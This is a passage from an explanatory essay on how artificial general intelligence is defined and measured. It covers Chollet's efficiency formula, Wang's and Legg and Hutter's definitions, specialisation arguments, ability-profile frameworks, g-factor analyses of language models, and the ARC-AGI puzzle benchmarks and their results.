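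The formula separates the system that learns from what it produces. A training algorithm, for example, produces a finished chess network, which Chollet calls a skill program. Only the skill program takes the final test. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

Intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The value of a task is simply how much the person doing the measuring cares about it. Skill is the level that counts as solving the task. The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that reaches this level, which I will call the solution for short:

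- Priors are the part of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that training offers and that the system does not yet have, added up step by step.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that would still be missing if we had both the untrained system and the simplest program that handles all the training cases perfectly.

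The full formula also averages over the different ways training might go, so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets partial credit.

Chollet explains the last term with an example. A system learning to label points on a line as true or false sees in training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. When the simplest rule from training also passes the test, the task has a generalisation difficulty of zero and adds nothing to the system's intelligence. This is almost the reverse of the emphasis of Legg and Hutter, who want to reward an agent for preferring simple explanations.

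The formula accounts for what the developer anticipated as well as the system's own experience. The untrained system includes whatever its developer built in, so a task that the developer had already solved also has a generalisation difficulty of about zero.

### Two systems compared

Suppose two systems learn to sort customers' complaints into categories. System A sorts 90 per cent correctly after a million practice cases, and System B sorts 80 per cent correctly after ten. A ranks higher on a measure based on scores, regardless of how much each system practised.

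Chollet says we should compare efficiency only at a fixed level of skill, so let us set the level at 80 per cent and suppose that A reached it near the end of its million cases. We also need to assume amounts of information, because the number of practice cases does not measure experience as Chollet defines it. Let the solution be 1,000 bits long.

B starts with 400 of those bits, so its priors are 0.4. Each of its ten cases supplies 40 more, so its experience is also 0.4. A starts with 100 bits, so its priors are 0.1. Each of A's million cases supplies, on average, a hundredth of a bit that A has not yet absorbed, which adds up to 10,000 bits, or an experience of 10. Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner has to encounter the same information many times, and that information counts each time until the learner has absorbed it.

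If the task has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.2 for both systems, B's result is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.20, and A's is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10.1 ≈ 0.016. By Chollet's measure, B is more than twelve times as intelligent as A on this task.

A's makers might object that the million cases were a general education rather than practice for this task, and that A can use what it learned in a hundred other tasks, as an adult uses their schooling in a new job. In that case, we should count what A learned as a prior. Only the part relevant to this task counts, and it counts once, however long A took to learn it. If this part comes to 700 bits and A now needs only a few fresh cases, worth 100 bits, its result becomes 0.20, the same as B's.

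A company that paid for the training might go further and divide A's experience of 10 among the hundred tasks, adding 0.1 per task to A's original priors of 0.1. Chollet's formula does not allow this, since it recalculates priors for each task, but it is a natural way to think about an investment.

| How we count A's million cases | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As practice for this task | 0.1 | 10 | 0.016 |
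| As knowledge A had before the task | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| As a cost shared among 100 tasks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| System B, for comparison | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The ranking therefore depends on what A's education contained and where we say it ended and practice began. If A had already learned to sort these complaints, it would start with the entire solution, so the generalisation difficulty and A's result would both be zero. People who don't know what is in a language model's training data can't tell which of these cases applies.

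Chollet admits that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical, and he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. By that standard, we should probably not compare A with B. This is sensible advice for a test designer, but it excludes many of the comparisons people most want to make, such as between a language model and a person.

Either system could score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure. If A did all its practice beforehand, its knowledge counts in full. If A has to practise during the test, it usually misses reward that B is already collecting.

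### Wang's definition

Neither formula accounts for how much computation a system uses. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions to his definition, but leaves them out because he thinks efficiency with information is more useful for AI research at present.

In 1995 the AGI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as an information-processing agent's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". To test a system against this definition, we would give it problems it doesn't know enough to solve with certainty, and too little time and memory to work through every possibility, then measure how well it adapts. Suppose two programs learn equally well from the same ten examples, but one takes a second on a phone and the other takes a week in a data centre. They would tie on Chollet's main formula, but a test based on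 Wang's definition would have to run both programs on the phone.

Legg and Hutter, who quote the definition, consider limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real machine has limited resources, a definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, they think it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency, the amount of intelligence a system achieves per unit of computation, as a separate and important quantity.

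Wang defines intelligence by how well an agent copes with insufficient knowledge and resources, and the rat and the human might cope equally well. The rat is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but Wang's definition does not require that. The two definitions do conflict over AIXI, which is the most intelligent agent possible on Legg and Hutter's scale. AIXI needs unlimited computation, so it never has to cope with insufficient resources and would not show intelligence in Wang's sense.

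### Specialisation and the no-free-lunch theorem

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, want the field to give up generality as a goal. They argue that people think of themselves as general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good only by human standards.

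Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks humans can't. It would not have to be good at all of them from the start. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to calling such a system general and to using human performance as the standard.

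Part of their case rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that no method of solving problems is better than any other when we average over all possible problems and count each one equally. The same idea applies to prediction. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and has to predict the third. Each pair can be followed by either 0 or 1, so any rule will be right for exactly four of the eight possible strings. A program can do better only if some strings are more likely than others and its rule suits the likely ones.

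Goldfeder and colleagues infer that a learner must make assumptions about the problems it will face, and that no system can feasibly handle every computable task. They also argue that a system that divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They therefore reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible.

Legg and Hutter had already answered the first objection in 2007 by noting that the theorem gives every problem the same weight, while their formula does not. The weights also help answer the second objection. Because their sum is finite, a finite number of environments carries nearly all of the weight, and an agent could score well without handling infinitely many. Doing well in enough of them may still be very hard, but the theorem doesn't show that it is impossible. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability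 over adaptability, but this criticism overlooks the reward that an agent loses while it is learning.

Chollet answers that tasks in our universe are a special selection, because the universe has particular laws of physics, and that a learner needs to suit only the tasks it could meet here. He accepts that learning requires assumptions, and he thinks people learn so efficiently because they are born with good ones, such as that objects don't suddenly vanish. People do worse on tasks that these assumptions don't suit. For example, they are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that goes to the farthest remaining point each time. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms.

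Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave LeCun's side a different reply in December 2025, which Elon Musk endorsed. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis thinks LeCun's side has confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

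Their argument is more convincing. Given unlimited time, a program that blindly tried one possibility after another could also learn a great deal, but nobody would call it a general intelligence for that reason. Chollet's reply is stronger because it explains how a learner with limited time could do well at the tasks that actually arise.

Goldfeder and colleagues, like their opponents, have to restrict the tasks that count towards SAI, because no system would adapt faster than any other if every possible learning problem counted equally. They include tasks that humans can do and other tasks that have utility, but they leave it to others to define utility.

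The practical disagreement is over whether to build one broad system or many specialized ones. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a program built specifically to predict protein structures, and write that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. They acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can do harm when they compete for capacity. The theorem does not show how much structure real tasks share, so experiments are needed to find out.

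### What researchers have measured

Nobody has measured universal intelligence, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, approximated it with a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs in a language with only eight commands and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so they did not have to calculate each program's complexity. To exclude programs that run forever, they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn.

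Legg and Veness tested six simple agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order they expected, from one that acted at random, with an AIQ of zero, to a rough approximation of AIXI at the top. In shorter trials the approximation no longer came first, apparently because its complicated model of the world took longer to learn. So which agent ranked as most intelligent depended partly on the length of the trial.

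Small changes to the reference machine, such as using more symbols, made no important difference to the results. This is mildly reassuring given the worst cases that Leike and Hutter later constructed, but Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine and called it one data point. They suggested that a more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that problems would come up about as often as they do in the real world. Such a machine would be much harder to develop.

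In the C-test, an earlier relative of universal intelligence, people or programs continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. Its designers replaced Kolmogorov complexity, the K in Legg and Hutter's formula, with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. According to Legg and Veness, the designers still had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a program of 15 symbols. Legg and Hutter report that people's results on the C-test were intuitively reasonable, but object that the test-taker only watches a pattern and never has to explore or act.

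Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a basic learning algorithm interactive tests in artificial worlds with three, six or nine states, where chance determined how one state led to another. The people did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that these random worlds suited algorithms. If so, the result supports Chollet's view that a measure of intelligence needs a scope that people care about, since few would conclude that the algorithm was as intelligent as a person.

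Chollet's stand-in for his formal measure is ARC, a set of visual puzzles. He chose unfamiliar puzzles, gave only a few examples of each, assumed that test-takers have the basic knowledge people are born with, and scored the share of puzzles solved. He did not calculate priors or experience in bits. The score therefore measures skill under conditions meant to make that skill hard to gain through built-in knowledge or extensive training.

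Wang's definition, as Legg and Hutter quote it, has no formula or units. Goldfeder and colleagues report no measurements of SAI, and anyone who wanted to measure it would first have to decide what "speed" means. System B needed far fewer practice cases than system A, but if it took a month to process each one, A might well have finished first.

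## Ability profiles and correlations between test scores

Nobody can calculate the general intelligence formulas for a real model. People who define AGI by a broad set of tests start instead from human ability testing, which psychologists have done for more than a century. Researchers can give a model many of the same tests.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted to replace the question of whether a system is AGI with a scale, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by how much of the driving the car does. Their Levels of AGI framework is a grid of performance against generality. The examples are theirs, from September 2023:

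| Level | Performance required | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | The voice assistant Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | Top 10 per cent of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | Top 1 per cent of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
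| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. They called ChatGPT an "Emerging AGI" because in 2023 it could write short essays as well as a competent person but was much weaker at mathematics and at getting facts right. They put Agüera y Arcas's idea of AGI at the same level. They agree with him that generality is crucial, but they think a system must also be reliably correct.

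Morris and colleagues include flexible competence in their framework. They call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. They also want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system passed most of the tasks at a given level, including the new ones, they would treat it as general at that level. They think any undiscovered failures would be too unusual to matter in practice.

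"Levels of AGI" proposes a benchmark but does not build it. The paper leaves open which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether any, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. If learning is one task among hundreds, a system could fail it and still count as a Competent AGI. Making it compulsory would bring the definition close to Chollet's.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that the framework has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, which leaves both decisions to a company that builds the models. The grid also has only two columns, with no place for a system that handles about half of what people can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in several steps, one of which is success in most human cognitive domains.

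### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Researchers developed the theory by giving people many different tests and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid and crystallised ability below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

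Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten broad abilities 10 points out of 100:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
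| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Of the ten, on-the-spot reasoning is closest to fluid ability, which means solving new problems. Induction, or working out the rule behind some examples, is worth 4 of its points. Deduction and understanding what other people know or believe are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. The test for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule and learn only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, understanding other people and planning, half marks for induction, and no marks for adaptation.

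Adaptation, probably the part of the framework closest to coping with an unfamiliar situation, is worth one point in a hundred. A system could score 80 per cent with no on-the-spot reasoning and no ability to store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call that system AGI, because they reserve the term for 100 per cent, but the equal weights matter when people use the total to judge how close a system is to AGI.

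The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 give some evidence that progress toward one goal accompanies progress toward the other. On-the-spot reasoning improved more than any other ability, accounting for 7 of the 30 points gained between the two models. But adaptation and memory storage, which a system would need in a new job, both stayed at zero. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project's web page. OpenAI has released newer models, so the profile is out of date.

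### Uneven profiles

A total can hide large gaps. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets a system make up for having no memory by being excellent at mathematics. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages:

Score(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, as percentages, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the plain average. When p is 0.5, we take the square root of each score, average the roots and square the result. Lower values of p pull the result further towards the weakest ability. The formula does not work when p is 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root. The coherence-based measure is the average of Score(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

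Suppose System C scores 60 per cent on every ability. System D scores 75 per cent on eight abilities but can't reason on the spot or store new memories. System E also scores 75 per cent on eight abilities, but it can't hear and scores zero for speed.

| | On-the-spot reasoning, memory storage | Hearing, speed | Other six abilities | Plain average | Score at p = 0.5 | Coherence-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
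| System C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System D | 0 | 75 | 75 | 60 | 48 | 21 |
| System E | 75 | 0 | 75 | 60 | 48 | 21 |

All three systems have the same plain average. The coherence-based measure separates C from the other two but doesn't distinguish D from E, even though E could work out an unfamiliar problem and remember the answer the next day, while D could do neither. The measure penalises all unevenness, but only some kinds make a system inflexible.

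Fourati defends the penalty by noting that human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one holds back the others. This is a good reason to penalise D, but not E. A deaf adult with full marks for everything except auditory processing would get 90 from the plain average but about 38 from Fourati's measure, even though deaf people clearly have general intelligence.

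The measure gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5. (Fourati starts from a plain average of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now report.) When Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70 to 19 per cent, mostly because of the zero for adaptation. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and the results depend on the number chosen. Using 0.1 per cent instead would double the 19 per cent score.

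Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, are closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support for the 24 per cent figure, because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and a harder set of puzzles would have produced lower results without any change in GPT-5.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in March 2026 avoids the problem of weights by having no total. A system gets a separate result for each of ten faculties:

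- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

Each result is the percentage of people in a human sample whom the system outperforms. The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it has finished secondary school. The Levels of AGI instead compare a system with people skilled at each task. Burnell and colleagues criticise Hendrycks and colleagues' framework for lacking a robust human comparison.

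System D's missing abilities would stand out in such a profile. Burnell and colleagues regard a result below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. They think a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, but they don't say that it would be AGI. Even a system in the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers everything people can do.

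The learning faculty has separate entries for learning from examples, rewards and punishments, watching others, and practice. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within a single session, and think a truly adaptable system should keep what it learns. Good tests of this faculty would measure much of what people mean by flexible competence.

Most of those tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks for other faculties are public, which exposes them to contamination. When they announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues also launched a Kaggle competition to create the missing evaluations. The profiles they published are of hypothetical systems, and they say researchers still need to find out how a weakness in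 each faculty affects practical work.

### Whether good scores go together

If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a few tests could replace a long list, and how the tests are weighted would matter less. People's scores follow this pattern. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, tends to have an above-average memory and to be good at spatial puzzles. The average correlation between two mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained it.

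Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73.

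A single factor, which can be thought of as one number for each model's general ability, accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in test scores between models. The comparable figure in people is 40 to 50 per cent.

Test scores correlate more strongly for models than for people, partly because of the tests used. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so luck affects its score less than a person's. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, which would include spatial puzzles. But the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test, which are also fairly alike, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

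In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and the basic ability to predict text. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and the three factors together explained 82 per cent of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. With only 29 models, the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards, and the researchers advise caution.

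Analyses of larger samples support a single factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance in scores across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. The paper presents this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

### Progress over time and specialisation

A general factor could appear just because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, checked this with 19 models that had results on the same five benchmarks. One factor explained 90 per cent of the variance, and still explained 77 per cent after Krakauer adjusted each score for the model's release date. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the pattern. Models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

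Krakauer also thinks that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released since September 2024. Models that reason at length before answering began to appear that September. The later group contains only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

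Krakauer's second piece of evidence comes from what was left in the scores after subtracting the general factor. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic problems with programming. Most of the other pairs had negative correlations, which the subtraction itself can explain. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, as these did, subtracting it leaves remainders that nearly cancel out for each model. That alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24, so the negative correlations are weak evidence that models trade one ability for another. The two positive pairs are more informative, though the correlation between mathematics and science was much weaker among models from the middle of 2024 than among earlier ones.

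### What the common factor measures

Psychologists use "general intelligence" for the tendency of test scores to correlate, which a group of people can show at any level of ability. By this standard, dogs and deer have a general factor too. Gignac and Szodorai had earlier proposed that AGI should also mean this pattern rather than human-level performance. A population of weak models could then show artificial general intelligence as clearly as a population of strong ones. This is a legitimate use of the term, but neither side in the dispute over AGI uses it that way. We can't infer from a common factor, however strong, that any model has reached human level.

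We also need to know whether the general factor reflects fluid or crystallised ability. Ilić and Gignac included three tests meant to measure fluid reasoning, which they describe as acceptable at best. Two consisted of mathematical problems. In the third, HellaSwag, the model chooses the most likely continuation of a short description. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath, and the right answer is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A person might reason this out, but a model could rely on the many stories about dogs in its training data. Ilić and Gignac found no separate factor for fluid reasoning, which could mean that it is part of the general factor or that these tests didn't measure it.

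Better tests of fluid ability in people may not solve this problem. Ilić and Gignac mention verbal tests, such as continuing the series A, C, E, G or completing "Lawyer is to Client as Doctor is to ____". Such questions test fluid ability only in someone who hasn't practised them much, so they could test crystallised ability in a model that has read thousands of them. We usually know far less about what a model has already seen than about what a schoolchild has.

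Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, and call it "artificial general ability". They discuss a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson program beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests for a computer. In the harder version, the computer would get no data or methods chosen to suit the tests and would have to organise the information for itself. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may meet this condition to some extent, because developers know they shouldn't train on benchmark questions. But developers could still train on similar material, and the tests that Ilić and Gignac used were public.

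### Why a factor may differ in people and models

Psychologists disagree about what *g* is, even in people. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy that causes people to do well on many tests. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small abilities, some of which it shared with other tests. The general factor would then be a useful summary of the scores without causing anything.

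Krakauer gives three reasons to be even more careful with models. People in a study are a sample from a natural population, but each new model is a deliberate attempt to improve on earlier ones. Developers train their models on much the same internet text. Companies also know the main benchmarks and try to do well on them, which could raise all the scores together.

A correlation between test scores can prove little by itself. Suppose, as an extreme case, that three models have each memorised part of a huge answer book that covers every benchmark. One knows 30 per cent of the answers in every subject, another 60 per cent and the third 90 per cent, and none can answer a question that isn't in the book. Their scores on any two benchmarks would correlate perfectly, and one factor would explain all the variance. Real models can answer many questions they have never seen, but we can't tell from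 a factor analysis of their scores how much of their success comes from what they learned beforehand.

Kearns (2026) argues more specifically, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the general factor is often a proxy for model size. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The paper analyses results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection. Larger models do better on almost everything, so researchers who leave size out of their analysis will tend to mistake its effect for intelligence.

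In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a model's size accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in its general ability, and most of the gains came below about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They had no usable information about the amount or quality of the training data, which could explain much of the rest. Even if size explained most of the general factor, that would not make the ability less real. Larger models might be better at solving problems in general, but they can also store more of their training data, and a general factor doesn't separate these two benefits.

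### Prediction as the test

Some researchers would answer these objections that a measure of ability is useful if it predicts results on tasks nobody has tried yet, whatever produces the scores. Psychologists still argue about the cause of human *g*, but it has earned much of its standing by predicting how well people do at school and at work. Burnell, Hao and colleagues also complained in 2023 that large benchmarks could not explain why a model failed or predict how it would do on a new task.

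Kearns uses prediction to compare ways of estimating ability. Standard factor analysis is based on the assumption that hidden abilities produce the scores, but it leaves out a model's size. Scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting performance from size, leave out measurement error. Kearns's method combines the two by treating size as an influence on a model's abilities, and those abilities as an influence on its scores, with some allowance for error. It fitted the leaderboard results better than standard factor analysis did, and it predicted scores on tasks that Kearns had held back more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

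This predictive success is better evidence of real abilities than a high correlation, since a method that had only fitted quirks of the benchmarks it was given should have done badly on the others. It also partly answers the objection about people and models, because if a factor makes accurate predictions about models, we don't need to assume that it means the same thing in both.

But a task can be new to the statistical method without being new to the language models. The tasks Kearns held back came from a well-known public benchmark, so developers could have prepared for them as easily as for the rest. Successfully predicting these scores shows that we can generalise from some ordinary benchmarks to others. To learn about flexible competence, a researcher would have to hold back tasks that were also unfamiliar to the models and their developers.

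Scores on familiar tests can accurately predict scores on unfamiliar ones even when every model fails most of the unfamiliar tasks. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 per cent on familiar tests, and 2, 4 and 6 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The correlation is perfect, so a model's familiar score predicts its unfamiliar score exactly, but all three models are nearly useless at the unfamiliar tasks. A study that reported only the correlation would make familiar tests look like an excellent substitute for unfamiliar ones.

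Weak correlations can mislead too. If every leading model scores between 96 and 98 per cent on the familiar tests, the small differences between them are mostly noise and will hardly correlate with anything. The same models might differ greatly on unfamiliar tasks, or all do well on them. Krakauer shows that the best models' scores bunch together like this on one benchmark after another, so the set of tests that can still separate those models keeps changing.

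So a buyer who needs a model for work much like the benchmarks can choose by the general factor with some confidence. The same ranking may well hold for work the models weren't prepared for, but the buyer would still have to try the top-ranked model on some of that work to find out whether it is good enough.

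## Tests made of unfamiliar puzzles and games

The designers of a test of flexible competence have to keep part of it secret until it begins. In the General Game Playing competition, which started in 2005, the organisers kept the games secret. Each program received a game's rules in a formal language shortly before it had to play, so its programmer had no time to prepare a strategy. But the rules did specify the legal moves and what counted as winning. In the Animal-AI Olympics of 2019, competitors could train their programs in a simulated arena with food, walls and ramps. The goal was always to get the food, but the organisers kept back the tests, which they had adapted from experiments on animals. One kind checked whether a program would keep looking for food that had gone out of sight.

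Many laboratories also used Atari video games as tests, but with less secrecy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* criticizes this work for lacking a truly hidden test set and for letting developers build too much of their own knowledge into the programs. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop to run contests on ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles. It now calls the puzzles ARC-AGI and has added two more versions, the latest of which does not even tell test-takers the goal.

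### ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle in the original version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of grids with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the rule turns a 3 × 3 grid into a 9 × 9 grid, as in this example, where # is a coloured cell and a dot is a black one:

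```
Input      Output

# # .      # # . # # . . . .
. # .      . # . . # . . . .
. . .      . . . . . . . . .
           . . . # # . . . .
           . . . . # . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
```

The output has nine blocks, one for each cell of the input. A coloured cell's block is a copy of the whole input, and a black cell's block is all black. Other puzzles have other rules, so remembering this one helps little with the next. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the newest version.

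The puzzles draw only on core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early with little teaching. For example, people know that objects persist when they move, and that a shape can be symmetrical or have an inside. The puzzles contain no language because, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains, a question in English would be unfair to anyone who didn't know English. Limiting the puzzles to core knowledge is a substitute for measuring prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula requires.

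Developers can study the public puzzles, but official scores come from a private set. The winner of the first contest, which drew 913 teams in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles. The winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models also did badly, even as developers made them much larger and their scores on other benchmarks rose.

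ARC Prize (2024) reported that the record rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during the 2024 contest. The main advance was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its own parameters using a puzzle's examples before it answers. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough" by OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 75.7 per cent on hidden puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when it could use far more computation.

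This performance was about as good as people's. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76 per cent on the public training puzzles and 64 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder version in March 2025. The format is the same, but a puzzle may require applying several rules in sequence, or contain symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to infer. People need about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

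The average person scored 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 3 per cent at its medium setting. We can't compare the drops in human and model scores exactly, because a different version of o3 had done so well in December and different people had taken the earlier test. Still, harder puzzles in a familiar format lowered people's scores and left the model able to solve almost none. The ability o3 had gained on the first set was much less general than the ability people brought to both.

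ARC Prize (2025) reported that the winning team in the 2025 contest scored 24.03 per cent on the private puzzles. The team trained a small model on artificially generated puzzles and then used test-time training, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. The contest doesn't allow internet access, which in effect excludes entries that call on a company's model. The best commercial model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent and cost $2.20 per puzzle.

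A year later the puzzles were no longer hard for either group. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 per cent in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's list of results. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25 per cent in the contest results of 4 December 2026, and that three other teams also passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model independently write and test programs that might turn the first grid of each pair into the second. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own.

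Much simpler systems can do surprisingly well. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning private score. Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program searches for short programs that explain the examples, and has some built-in pattern-matchers for core knowledge. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each.

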